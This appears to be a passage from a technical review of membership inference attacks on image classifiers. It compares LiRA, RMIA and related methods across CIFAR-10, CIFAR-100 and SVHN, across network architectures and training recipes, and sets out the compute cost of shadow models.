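Carlini and colleagues also started with a single loss threshold and added the parts of LiRA one at a time. Each figure is the TPR at 0.1% FPR.

| Parts included | CIFAR-10, online | CIFAR-10, offline | CIFAR-100, online | CIFAR-100, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + threshold for each image | 1.7% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
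| + log(p/(1−p)) transform | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| + Gaussian likelihood | 5.6% | 4.7% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| + several queries per image | 8.4% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 22.3% |

The transform and the extra queries are useful only when the attack sets a separate threshold for each image. With a single threshold for all images, the two together raise the TPR only to 0.1%, which is chance.

By itself, the transform barely helps the online attack on CIFAR-10 and hurts it on CIFAR-100, but it roughly triples the offline attack's TPR on both. The thresholds probably explain the difference. At this stage, the online attack scores an image by how far the target's confidence lies above the midpoint between the IN and OUT means, while the offline attack scores it by how far the confidence lies above the OUT mean. A typical member's confidence exceeds the OUT mean by the full distance between the two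 means, but exceeds the midpoint by only half that distance. Measuring from the midpoint works well for judging a single image but poorly for ranking thousands of images against each other.

The Gaussian step repairs the scale. When the IN and OUT models have the same variance σ², the logarithm of the likelihood ratio simplifies to

(μ_in − μ_out)(φ − m)/σ²

where μ_in and μ_out are the two means, m is their midpoint and φ is the target's transformed confidence. The attack still measures the distance from the midpoint. But it now gives more weight to images on which training makes a large difference, and less to images whose confidence varies a lot between models. On CIFAR-100, this raises the online TPR from 2.8% to 24.1%.

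Networks usually train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image, so they have a low loss on those copies too. The attacker can therefore make extra queries to the target with the same kinds of copies and fit the Gaussians to all the outputs together.

| Queries per image | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original image) | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (with its mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
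| 18 (mirror images and shifts) | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 (all the flips and shifts used in training) | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Adding the mirror image alone provides most of the gain, and using more than 18 queries brings no further improvement. This is why 18 has become the usual number, which Jebreel and Sánchez also use. LiRA treats the 18 outputs as independent, although they all come from nearly the same image. If each output had a ratio of 6, the combined ratio would be about 100 trillion. LiRA's ratios are therefore unreliable as real odds, but they are useful for ranking images, and the tester then picks a threshold on that ranking.

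Access to the model's weights seems to help the attack only slightly. When Carlini and colleagues gave the attack the size of the loss gradient at each image, which requires the weights, the AUC rose but the TPR at low FPRs did not.

### How many shadow models are enough

Using more than 64 shadow models adds little benefit. For each image, half of the models are IN models and half are OUT models. With fewer than 64, the standard attack quickly gets worse because it has too few values to estimate a variance. The shared-variance version works better in that range, and with as few as 16 models it performs almost as well as the full attack. With many models, the standard attack is slightly better. At 1,024 models, switching to a shared variance lowered the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 7.9%.

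Even with 256 models, the shared variance sometimes works better than the per-image variance. Jebreel and Sánchez identified more members with the per-image variance on their baseline targets (10.3% against 9.1% on CIFAR-10). On CIFAR-10 targets trained with stronger measures against overfitting, they identified more with the shared variance (3.5% against 2.7%). On CIFAR-100 targets trained the same way, the per-image variance again worked better. Both versions use the same trained models, so a tester can run both with almost no extra computation.

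### Attacks for small budgets

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA for people who can train only one or two shadow models. It compares the image under test with many other images that the target did not train on:

1. Divide the target's confidence on the image by the average confidence of the shadow models on it.
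2. Do the same for a large number of comparison images from the general population.
3. Count the share of comparison images whose ratio is lower than that of the image under test, by at least some factor γ (1 in the simplest setting). This share is the score.

For the two images in the LiRA example, the shadow models' average confidence would be about 0.90 on the unusual image and 0.988 on the ordinary one, giving ratios of 1.10 and 1.002. If 97% of the comparison images have a ratio below 1.10, the unusual image scores 0.97. With γ set to 1, flagging every image that scores at least 0.999 should give an FPR of about 0.1%, so the attacker can aim directly for a particular error rate.

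The average confidence should weight IN and OUT models equally. In the offline version, which has only OUT models, the attacker scales their average up to account for the higher confidence that IN models would have. RMIA needs so few models because it never estimates how much each image's confidence varies between them. Instead, the attacker uses thousands of comparison images to see how large a ratio non-members can reach, and each image requires only one query.

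Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that, with a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's and RMIA identified ten times as many members as LiRA with no false positives. Across their datasets, which include CIFAR-10, RMIA's TPR at low FPRs was two to four times that of earlier attacks with one or two shadow models. These comparisons test LiRA in its weakest setting, since one shadow model gives no variance for an individual image.

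They also say that RMIA beats LiRA at every budget, but this is disputed. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that RMIA can find more members with limited resources, but not when the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. They did not run RMIA themselves and rely on a 2025 study by Pollock and colleagues, in which LiRA identified substantially more vulnerable records at a 0.1% FPR, including nearly all of those that RMIA found. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, ran both attacks with 200 shadow models on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and LiRA had the highest success rate. This result is consistent with Pollock and colleagues' findings, although success rate is an average measure and therefore less informative about low FPRs. RMIA is the better choice with one or two shadow models, and LiRA is probably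 better with a few hundred.

Quantile regression needs no shadow models. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) record the target model's scores on images it did not train on. They then train one new model to predict, from an image, a threshold that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed. The attack flags an image as a member if the target's score is at or above the predicted threshold. The new model can have any architecture, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the target was built.

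The model learns such thresholds by minimising the pinball loss. For a predicted threshold t and an actual score s, the loss is α(t − s) when the threshold is too high and (1 − α)(s − t) when it is too low. With α at 0.1%, a threshold that is too low incurs 999 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises the predicted thresholds until only about one score in a thousand lies above them.

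On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, this single model outperformed LiRA with two to eight shadow models, and also LiRA's published results with 64. On CIFAR-10 it beat the single loss threshold but did worse than the shadow-model attacks. Bertran and colleagues found that whenever LiRA won, its implied thresholds also had a lower pinball loss. So the approach was sound, but their model had not learned the thresholds well enough, which they attributed to the smaller amount of data. With 25,000 non-members and α at 0.1%, only about 25 images should lie above their thresholds, which is very little to learn from. Any non-members used for this training also cannot be used to test the attack.

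### Newer attacks and rankings

*Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models* (Xu and Tan, 2025) changes how LiRA trains its shadow models and how it scores each image. Through distillation, the shadow models learn to reproduce the target's output probabilities on the attacker's own images instead of the true labels, in the hope that this transfers some information about the target's training set. A trained neural network, like the one in Shokri and colleagues' attack, replaces the likelihood ratio, but it also takes the shadow models' outputs on the image as input.

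Xu and Tan report that their attack outperforms existing ones on three datasets and four architectures with similar compute. They say LiRA misses members with low self-influence, which they define as the difference between the target's transformed confidence on an image and the average over OUT models. This nearly follows from LiRA's definition, since the offline version scores images by this same difference divided by the standard deviation. It is still a limitation, and a method that uses more than the true-class confidence might overcome it.

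A tester can reuse ordinary shadow models against any number of targets trained in the same way, but distilled shadow models copy a single target, so the tester must train a new set for each one. Measuring how much the attack's success varies between targets therefore takes a lot of compute. Until someone measures this at low FPRs, LiRA remains the safer reference.

Dorseuil and colleagues address a different need. A developer who already knows what is in the training set may only want to know which images are most exposed. They estimate how much the loss on each image would rise if the model had not trained on it, using one trained model and only its last layer. For a model with two classes, their better-performing estimate on CIFAR is

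((1 − p)/p) × (h/(1 − h))

where p is the confidence in the true class and h is the leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an image affects the model's own prediction on it. An image is exposed if it is both unusual and poorly fitted.

To test this, they used LiRA with 200 shadow models to find the most vulnerable 1% of training images, then checked how many of these were in the top 5% of their own ranking. On CIFAR-10 with a small CNN, 63% were, compared with 54% for a ranking by training loss and 5% for a random ranking. On CIFAR-100 with a 20-layer residual network, 37% were, compared with 24% for the loss ranking. Their method is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models. It works well as a first filter, but it misses many of the most vulnerable images. It also gives no TPR or FPR, so it cannot replace LiRA in a benchmark.

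### What the shadow models cost

In 2026, Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with one Nvidia RTX 4080, a consumer graphics card. This took about 29 hours, or about seven minutes per model. The wide residual networks they used for CIFAR-100 took 33 hours. Querying all the models 18 times per image and computing the scores added 15% to 17% to these times.

Scaling down from the 29 hours gives a rough idea of what smaller budgets buy on CIFAR-10:

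| Shadow models | Training time | Suitable attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Single loss threshold, or quantile regression with one extra model |
| 1 or 2 | 7 to 14 minutes | RMIA |
| 16 | just under 2 hours | LiRA with shared variance |
| 64 | about 7 hours | LiRA, with most of the benefit |
| 256 | 29 hours | LiRA at full strength |

Almost anyone with a suitable graphics card can therefore run a single audit with the full 256 shadow models. Comparisons take much longer because each new architecture or training recipe needs its own set of shadow models. Ten recipes would take about 12 days on the same card at 256 models each, or about three days at 64. A sensible compromise is to use 64 models per recipe for a first comparison and the full 256 for the few recipes that matter most.

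It is more controversial whether a real attacker would use this much compute. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) class any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost. They argue that an attack is largely impractical once it takes as much compute as training the target. By this standard, both LiRA with 256 models and RMIA with two need far too much compute.

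The argument is convincing for very large models, because almost no one has 256 times the compute needed to train one. It is much weaker for small models, since an attacker can train 256 CIFAR-sized models in just over a day and, with the offline attack, reuse them for every new image. A rule that groups attacks needing two extra models with those needing 256 also ignores most of the difference in compute between them. Developers testing their own models have a different reason to use the stronger attack, since a weak one can make a leaky model look safe.

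## How results differ between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

With the same attack, network and training recipe, results can differ severalfold between datasets. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained 128 ResNet-18 models on each CIFAR dataset, using about 30,000 of the 60,000 images for each model, and ran LiRA against ten of them. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA identified 8.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 34.2% on CIFAR-100. Carlini and colleagues (2021) reported a similar contrast (8.4% and 27.6%). Jebreel and Sánchez found a smaller difference, but they used a different architecture for each dataset.

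### Why CIFAR-100 leaks more

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so Li and colleagues' models trained on about 3,000 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 300 on CIFAR-100. A network trained on 300 pictures of otters and 300 of beavers often confuses new ones, but it can still learn the right label for every training picture. Both groups of models classified essentially all their training images correctly. Test accuracy was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 70.3% on CIFAR-100, so the generalisation gaps were about 7 and 30 points.

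Memorisation connects this gap to leakage. Vitaly Feldman defined an image's memorisation score as the probability that a model classifies the image correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. A model rarely classifies an image with a score of 0.9 correctly without having trained on it. Averaged over the training set, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is roughly the test accuracy, so the average score is close to the generalisation gap. For these models, it would be about 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100.

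Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023) prove in *Why Train More?* that an attacker who knows the rest of the training set can reach a membership advantage on any one image at least as large as its memorisation score. The proof uses the label-checking rule, which guesses that an image is a member if the model labels it correctly. The rule's TPR on that image is the probability of a correct label when the image is in the training set, and its FPR is the probability when the image is left out. The memorisation score is the TPR minus the FPR.

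Stronger attacks also work better on memorised images. Li and colleagues sorted CIFAR-100 images by published memorisation scores and checked which ones each attack found. LiRA was the most reliable at finding the most memorised images, and attacks with one global threshold were the least likely to find them. CIFAR-100 has many more of these images for LiRA to find.

The gap predicts differences between datasets better than differences between models trained on one dataset. When Li and colleagues varied the data augmentation on CIFAR-10, the gap's correlation with attack success was 0.71 for a simple attack based on the model's highest confidence, but only 0.22 for LiRA.

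### The same images with 20 labels

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different images, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the class labels. Chen and colleagues came closer to doing so by training on CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes and again with its 20 superclasses. Their standard setup was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, and they changed one part of it at a time. They ran 14 attacks or attack variants, using five shadow models where an attack needed them. For the results below, they chose each attack's thresholds using the true membership labels, so the balanced accuracies are close to the best each attack could achieve.

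| | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 62.3% | 74.6% | 89.1% |
| Generalisation gap | 37.6 points | 25.4 points | 10.9 points |
| Label-checking rule (calculated from the gap) | 68.8% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| Best balanced accuracy of any attack | 82.0% | 74.7% | 66.2% |
| Best TPR at 0.1% FPR | 9.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

Switching to superclasses lowered the best balanced accuracy by 7.3 points. The smaller gap alone lowers the label-checking rule's accuracy by 6.1 points, so it could account for most of the drop. Chen and colleagues also attribute the drop to a model with 20 outputs giving the attacker less information than one with 100. That may matter for attacks that read the whole output, but their attack that uses a single confidence value per image fell just as far, from 81.9% to 74.6%, so the number of outputs is probably a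 minor factor.

The loss ratio would have been misleading here. It rose from about 312 with 100 classes to about 409 with 20, even though the attacks did worse. The training loss had fallen by nearly half, to 0.0029, and the ratio is very sensitive to changes in such a small divisor.

The relative change was larger at an FPR of 0.1%. RMIA found 9.4% of members with 100 classes and 2.1% with 20, and an attack that sets a separate modified-entropy threshold for each class dropped from 8.9% to 0.5%. These figures are rough because the test accuracies are all multiples of 0.02 points, which suggests 5,000 non-members and therefore only five false positives at this FPR. The best attack also changes between datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was LiRA, while RMIA found no members. With only five shadow models, all of them OUT models, LiRA is much weaker here than in Li and colleagues' experiments.

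Membership inference still works better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 when the attacker doesn't know the best thresholds. When Chen and colleagues set the thresholds with shadow models, the best balanced accuracy was 80.5% on CIFAR-100 and 61.0% on CIFAR-10, a slightly wider gap than with the best thresholds.

Grouping CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 20 superclasses reduces the number of classes and also gives each class five times as many images. Lange, Heykeroth and Rahm (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, separated the two effects by deleting whole classes. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two greyscale datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and reduced each from ten classes to three. The remaining classes kept all their images, so the training set shrank. A smaller training set usually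 makes overfitting worse, yet offline LiRA became less successful. The same happened when they cut CIFAR-100 from 47 classes to three. The number of classes therefore seems to matter even when the number of images per class stays the same.

Wrong labels have the opposite effect to superclasses. Chen and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. The gap widened to 50.5 points and the best balanced accuracy rose to 87.5%. But the best TPR at 0.1% FPR was 9.2%, about the same as with clean labels. A wider gap therefore doesn't always let an attacker identify more members with confidence.

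### Examples per class

The clearest evidence that leakage falls as classes get more training images comes from fine-tuned models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large photo dataset, and fine-tuned them on varying numbers of images per class from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tissue images. For most attacks, the TPR at a fixed FPR fell steadily as the number of images per class grew. The decline fits a power law that Tobaben and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which each doubling of the images per class reduces leakage by about the same proportion.

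The exception was the Inverse Hessian Attack, whose success went up and down as the classes grew. On PatchCamelyon it beat all the other attacks at the largest sizes. The Inverse Hessian Attack assumes a far more powerful attacker, who has the model's weights and every training image except the one being tested.

This power law may not hold for models trained from scratch, which are the usual targets on these benchmarks. A pretrained network has already learned most of the visual features used in the new task, and the main experiments fine-tuned only its last layer. In the same study, LiRA behaved differently on a wide residual network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 than on a pretrained copy with a newly trained last layer.

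There is less evidence for models trained from scratch. Shokri and colleagues' attack became less precise as they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set, which fits the general trend. Lange and colleagues reduced the number of images per class from 5,000 to as few as 50, and report that leakage rose as the models began to overfit, then fell as the models stopped working. At 100 images per class, the average F1 score (a measure of classification quality, where 1 is perfect) had dropped from 0.89 to 0.19.

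That later fall doesn't mean small classes are safe, because the models trained on the smallest classes had probably not trained long enough to fit their own members. Lange and colleagues trained every model for 30 epochs in batches of 256. This gives almost 5,900 weight updates with ten classes of 5,000 images, but only about 120 with ten classes of 100. To isolate the effect of class size, a tester would need to train each model until its training accuracy levels off.

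Small classes inside a larger dataset are a separate risk. Lange and colleagues also made the classes unequal, removing up to 90% of the images from the smallest one. The attack found far more members in the smallest classes than in the others, but its average over all classes barely changed. SVHN's classes are already unequal, so a dataset-wide average may understate the risk to images of the rarer digits.

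### SVHN

Published SVHN results are hard to compare because the target models trained on such different numbers of SVHN images.

| Study | SVHN images used to train the target | Network | Test performance on SVHN | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | about 30,000 | small CNN | 92.6% accuracy | LiRA, 127 shadow models | 5.3% TPR at 0.1% FPR; 57.7% balanced accuracy |
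| Lange and colleagues | official training set | small CNN | F1 score of 0.89 | Offline LiRA, 32 shadow models | 71% AUC |
| Peng and colleagues | 2,000 (main text) or 5,000 (appendix) | ResNet-18 | not reported | OSLO | 9% TPR at 0.9% FPR |
| Choi and colleagues | up to 1,000, mixed with MNIST | small CNN | 64.8% accuracy | LiRA, 2,000 shadow models | 51.5% TPR at 0.1% FPR on the SVHN images |

The first two studies also attacked the same network trained on CIFAR-10, so they give the best idea of how much SVHN's easier task matters. In Lange and colleagues' tests, the AUC was 71% on SVHN and 86% on CIFAR-10, where the F1 score was only 0.78. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference. With their small CNN, LiRA found 5.3% of members on SVHN and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. The SVHN result had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the ten targets, so this difference could easily be chance. Their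 main CIFAR-10 result of 8.2% comes from a ResNet-18, and comparing it directly with the SVHN figure would make the effect of the dataset look more than twice as large. (Both studies also flipped training images left to right, which makes little sense for digits and may have made SVHN harder than usual.)

SVHN therefore seems to leak somewhat less than CIFAR-10 when the network and training set size are similar. Lange and colleagues looked for an image property that might predict this. The entropy of the pixel values, a measure of how varied they are, rises from MNIST to Fashion-MNIST to SVHN to CIFAR-10, and so does the attack's AUC. But the classification task gets harder in the same order, and four datasets are too few to tell which of the two matters. Converting the images to greyscale made almost no difference to the AUC, which stayed the same on SVHN and rose by one point on CIFAR-10.

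Small training sets can cancel out the advantage of an easier task. Peng and colleagues' attack, OSLO, uses only the target model's predicted label. The attacker alters an image just enough that models not trained on it misclassify it, then submits the altered image to the target. If the target still predicts the correct label, the attacker concludes that the image is a member.

On SVHN, OSLO flagged 90 of 1,000 members and 9 of 1,000 non-members. On CIFAR-10, at a setting that also flagged 9 non-members, it flagged 78 members. The two ResNet-18 targets thus leaked about equally. The SVHN target had an easier task, but it trained on no more than a fifth as many images, which probably raised its leakage to a similar level. On CIFAR-100, OSLO flagged 18.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, about twice the share on either other dataset.

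Peng and colleagues' headline figures are less suitable for ranking the datasets because each precision was measured at a different recall and FPR. Precision is 90.9% at 9% recall on SVHN, 96.2% at 5% recall on CIFAR-10 and 92.0% at 44.7% recall on CIFAR-100. The corresponding FPRs are about 0.9%, 0.2% and 3.9%.

Choi and colleagues' result is about ten times as high as Li and colleagues', but it measures the attack on SVHN images that made up less than 2% of the data. Choi and colleagues converted 1,000 SVHN images to greyscale and added them to 60,000 MNIST digits. Their small CNN classified 90.1% of the SVHN training images correctly but 64.8% of the SVHN test images. At a 0.1% FPR, LiRA identified 51.5% of the SVHN members but 2.15% of members overall. The 51.5% is less precise than it looks, because each target had at most about 500 SVHN non-members, so a single false positive gives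 an FPR of at least 0.2%.

The rarity of SVHN images in the training set is a more likely cause of such a high figure than the conversion to greyscale, which made no difference in Lange and colleagues' tests. The network had at most 100 SVHN examples of each digit, and nearly everything else it trained on looked quite different. Many of the SVHN images still had low vulnerability scores, so being unusual was not enough to expose an image. When Choi and colleagues added only SVHN images with memorisation scores above 0.8, LiRA found every member among them at the same FPR.

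## How the choice of architecture changes the result

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' LiRA attack found slightly more members on a ResNet-18 than on a small CNN. Other comparisons of architectures range from no clear difference to a threefold one. The large differences are mostly between networks that also differ in how closely they fit their training images, so it is hard to say how much the architecture itself contributes.

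### The usual target models

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters, usually 3×3 pixels, across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those responses. The "small CNN" in benchmark papers has a few such layers but no standard size. Each 3×3 filter has nine weights for every filter in the previous layer, so doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights.

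VGG-11 is a deeper stack of the same kind, with eight convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Residual networks (ResNets) add shortcuts that carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the output, which makes deep networks easier to train. ResNet-18 is the most common target today. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses it as the main target on CIFAR and describes it as having eight blocks of two convolutional layers each, which the first convolution and the final classification layer bring to 18 layers. The wide ResNet WRN-28-k has 28 layers and k times the basic number of filters in each block, so its number of weights grows roughly as k squared.

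Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use attention, which computes for each patch a weighted mixture of information from other patches. The Swin Transformer restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares two sizes of Swin Transformer, Swin-T and Swin-S, with ResNets of similar size.

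| Architecture | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer CNN | varies | – | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 9 | – | 62% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 89% to 94% | 62% |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 82% to 87% | 53% to 62% |
| WRN-28-1, -2 and -10 | 0.4, 1.5 and 36.5 | 94% (WRN-28-2) | – |
| Swin-T (Zhang and colleagues) | 28 | 83% to 86% | 56% to 60% |
| Swin-T, pretrained (Chen and colleagues) | 28 | – | 85% |

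The weight counts for ResNet-50 and Swin-T come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the layer sizes of the standard designs (for VGG-11, the convolutional layers only). The accuracies come from membership inference papers, which train their target models on only part of the data, so they are lower than the same networks can reach with all 50,000 training images. On SVHN, even Li and colleagues' small CNN reached 92.6% accuracy.

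ResNet-50 has twice as many weights as ResNet-18, but its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is lower because the papers used different training recipes and training set sizes. Comparing a ResNet-50 from one paper with a ResNet-18 from another is therefore weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

### Six architectures on CIFAR-100

Chen and colleagues varied the architecture in their standard CIFAR-100 setup. They trained five of the networks from scratch, but Swin-T performed poorly that way, so they started it from weights pretrained on ImageNet. As in their dataset comparison, they chose thresholds using the true membership labels.

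| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Label-checking rule (calculated) | Best balanced accuracy | Best TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer CNN | 64.1% | 47.8% | 58.1% | 65.2% | 3.3% |
| VGG-11 | 99.98% | 61.9% | 69.0% | 82.0% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.98% | 62.3% | 68.8% | 82.0% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.99% | 60.9% | 69.6% | 83.9% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.98% | 61.9% | 69.0% | 82.3% | 8.0% |
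| Swin-T, pretrained | 98.9% | 85.3% | 56.8% | 67.9% | 2.9% |

The best attack scored 16.8 points higher on ResNet-18 than on the 4-layer CNN, but the CNN is also a much worse classifier. It misclassified more than a third of its own training images, so there was little memorisation for an attacker to detect. The label-checking rule, which depends only on the generalisation gap, would score 10.7 points higher on ResNet-18, so the wider gap could account for nearly two-thirds of the difference in the best attack's score.

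Differences in confidence can explain much of the rest. The CNN's mean losses correspond to a geometric mean confidence in the correct label of about 29% on members and 12% on test images, compared with 99.5% and 19% for ResNet-18. An attacker who uses confidences therefore gets a far clearer signal from ResNet-18, even on test images that both networks classify correctly.

Chen and colleagues' training log offers a closer match. At epoch 40 of 200, their ResNet-18 had almost the same fit as the finished CNN:

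| | 4-layer CNN, finished | ResNet-18, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 64.06% | 64.04% |
| Test accuracy | 47.82% | 48.14% |
| Mean training loss | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Mean test loss | 2.15 | 2.10 |

Attack accuracy on ResNet-18, measured every ten epochs, rises steadily during training, along with the generalisation gap. A ResNet-18 stopped early is much harder to attack than a finished one, even though the architecture is the same. The low score on the CNN is therefore weak evidence that small CNNs protect their training data. Training the CNN for longer, or giving it more filters, might remove much of the apparent protection.

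VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ in design but fit the data almost equally well. VGG-11 has no shortcuts, and ResNet-50 has more than twice as many weights as either of the others. The best attacks on these three models have balanced accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, which is well within sampling error. The best attack on ResNet-34 scored almost two points higher, but ResNet-34 also had the widest generalization gap.

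The TPRs at 0.1% FPR don't support a ranking of these four networks either, because each is probably based on only five false positives and the order changes with the attack. With the modified-entropy attack, ResNet-34 had the lowest TPR of the four (7.1%) and ResNet-18 the highest (8.9%), although ResNet-34 had the highest balanced accuracy.

Swin-T shows that matching architectures on generalisation gap alone isn't enough. Its gap was smaller than the 4-layer CNN's (13.6 points against 16.2), yet the best balanced accuracy of attacks on it was 2.7 points higher. The CNN had a high loss on members and non-members alike, while Swin-T fitted nearly all its members closely. When the attacker had to set thresholds with shadow models, the networks kept the same order, with best scores of 63.3% for the CNN, 65.2% for Swin-T and 80.5% for ResNet-18.

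### Wider networks

The best-known evidence that larger networks leak more comes from Carlini and colleagues, who in 2021 trained CNNs with 16, 32 and 64 filters and wide residual networks of widths 1, 2 and 10 on CIFAR-10. All six used the same optimiser and the same random flips and shifts. They attacked the models with online LiRA, using 64 shadow models and a shared variance. When the shadow models had the target's architecture, the TPR at 0.1% FPR rose with network size in both families.

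The WRN family is a clean test of width, because the number of layers stays at 28 while the number of weights grows about a hundredfold from WRN-28-1 to WRN-28-10. Widening the network without changing the rest of the recipe increases leakage. But a wider network also fits its training images more closely under the same recipe, so the experiment doesn't show that a wide network leaks more than a narrow one trained to the same loss.

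Carlini and colleagues also pooled CNNs and WRNs of various sizes, trained with different optimisers and augmentations. Networks with wider generalisation gaps tended to leak more, but some with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in TPR. Networks with higher test accuracy also clearly tended to leak more. These trends seem to conflict, since higher test accuracy usually means a smaller gap. A plausible explanation is that larger networks classify more new images correctly but also push the loss on their training images closer to zero, which LiRA can detect even when the gap is small.

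Carlini and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as small among the public CIFAR-10 models they attacked, although the attack worked better on a ResNet-18 than on MobileNet-v2, a compact network designed for phones.

Jebreel and Sánchez provide a newer comparison with exact figures. Their main CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18, but they tested individual changes to the training recipe on WRN-28-2. They used two of the recipes on both architectures. The baseline recipe uses flips, crops and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image), with no dropout. The stronger one uses flips, crops, rotation, colour changes and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), with 10% dropout and twice the weight decay.

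| | WRN-28-2, baseline | ResNet-18, baseline | WRN-28-2, stronger recipe | ResNet-18, stronger recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 93.8% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| Mean training loss | 0.0079 | 0.0032 | 0.213 | 0.135 |
| Mean test loss | 0.206 | 0.227 | 0.303 | 0.254 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 5.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

All four columns use the same attack variant, online LiRA with a shared variance and thresholds set on the target. Jebreel and Sánchez measured 10.3% on the baseline ResNet-18 with per-image variances, and using that figure instead would exaggerate the difference by more than a third.

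Every network could train for up to 100 epochs, but training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, and the attack used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The two networks may therefore have trained for different numbers of epochs. Jebreel and Sánchez give 256 shadow models as their general setting but don't repeat the number for the WRN-28-2 runs. Using fewer would probably make little difference, since LiRA with a shared variance works almost as well with 16.

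The difference is too large to be chance. Across the 256 ResNet-18 targets, the TPR had a standard deviation of 0.5 points under the baseline recipe and 0.4 under the stronger one, while the two architectures differed by 3.2 and 2.3 points. ResNet-18 has more than seven times as many weights as WRN-28-2, so the result agrees with the 2021 finding. But the two networks also differ in depth and width. ResNet-18 has fewer layers, with up to 512 filters per layer compared with up to 128 in WRN-28-2.

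Here too, the networks differ in how closely they fit the training data. ResNet-18 had the lower training loss under both recipes, by a factor of about 2.5 in the baseline. The two baseline networks are within 0.2 points of each other in test accuracy, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer WRN-28-2, which leaks a third less. Architecture still matters less than the recipe. Leaving out Cutout alone raised the TPR on WRN-28-2 from 5.9% to 8.5%, most of the way to the ResNet-18 figure.

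### CNNs and vision transformers

Zhang and colleagues concluded that transformers leak more than CNNs. They paired ResNet-50 with Swin-T and ResNet-101 with Swin-S, and trained all four with the same transformer-style recipe: 300 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, CutMix, and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). Every target model reached more than 99% training accuracy. For LiRA, they split the data in half, as Carlini and colleagues did.

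| LiRA target | Test accuracy | AUC | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 60.1% | 3.2% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 86.3% | 73.8% | 65.5% | 3.7% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 87.1% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 3.3% ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-S | 86.4% | 73.9% | 65.8% | 3.8% ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 23.8% ± 2.1 |
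| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 60.0% | 97.6% | 91.1% | 28.5% ± 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 56.5% | 93.8% | 84.8% | 21.3% ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-S | 59.0% | 96.4% | 89.8% | 31.0% ± 1.7 |

Attacks are more successful against the transformer in every pair and on every measure. On CIFAR-100 the transformer also has higher test accuracy, so its generalisation gap is smaller and can't explain why attacks on it are more successful. The evidence is weakest for the most important comparison, TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10, where the difference is only about half a point, little more than the spread between repeats.

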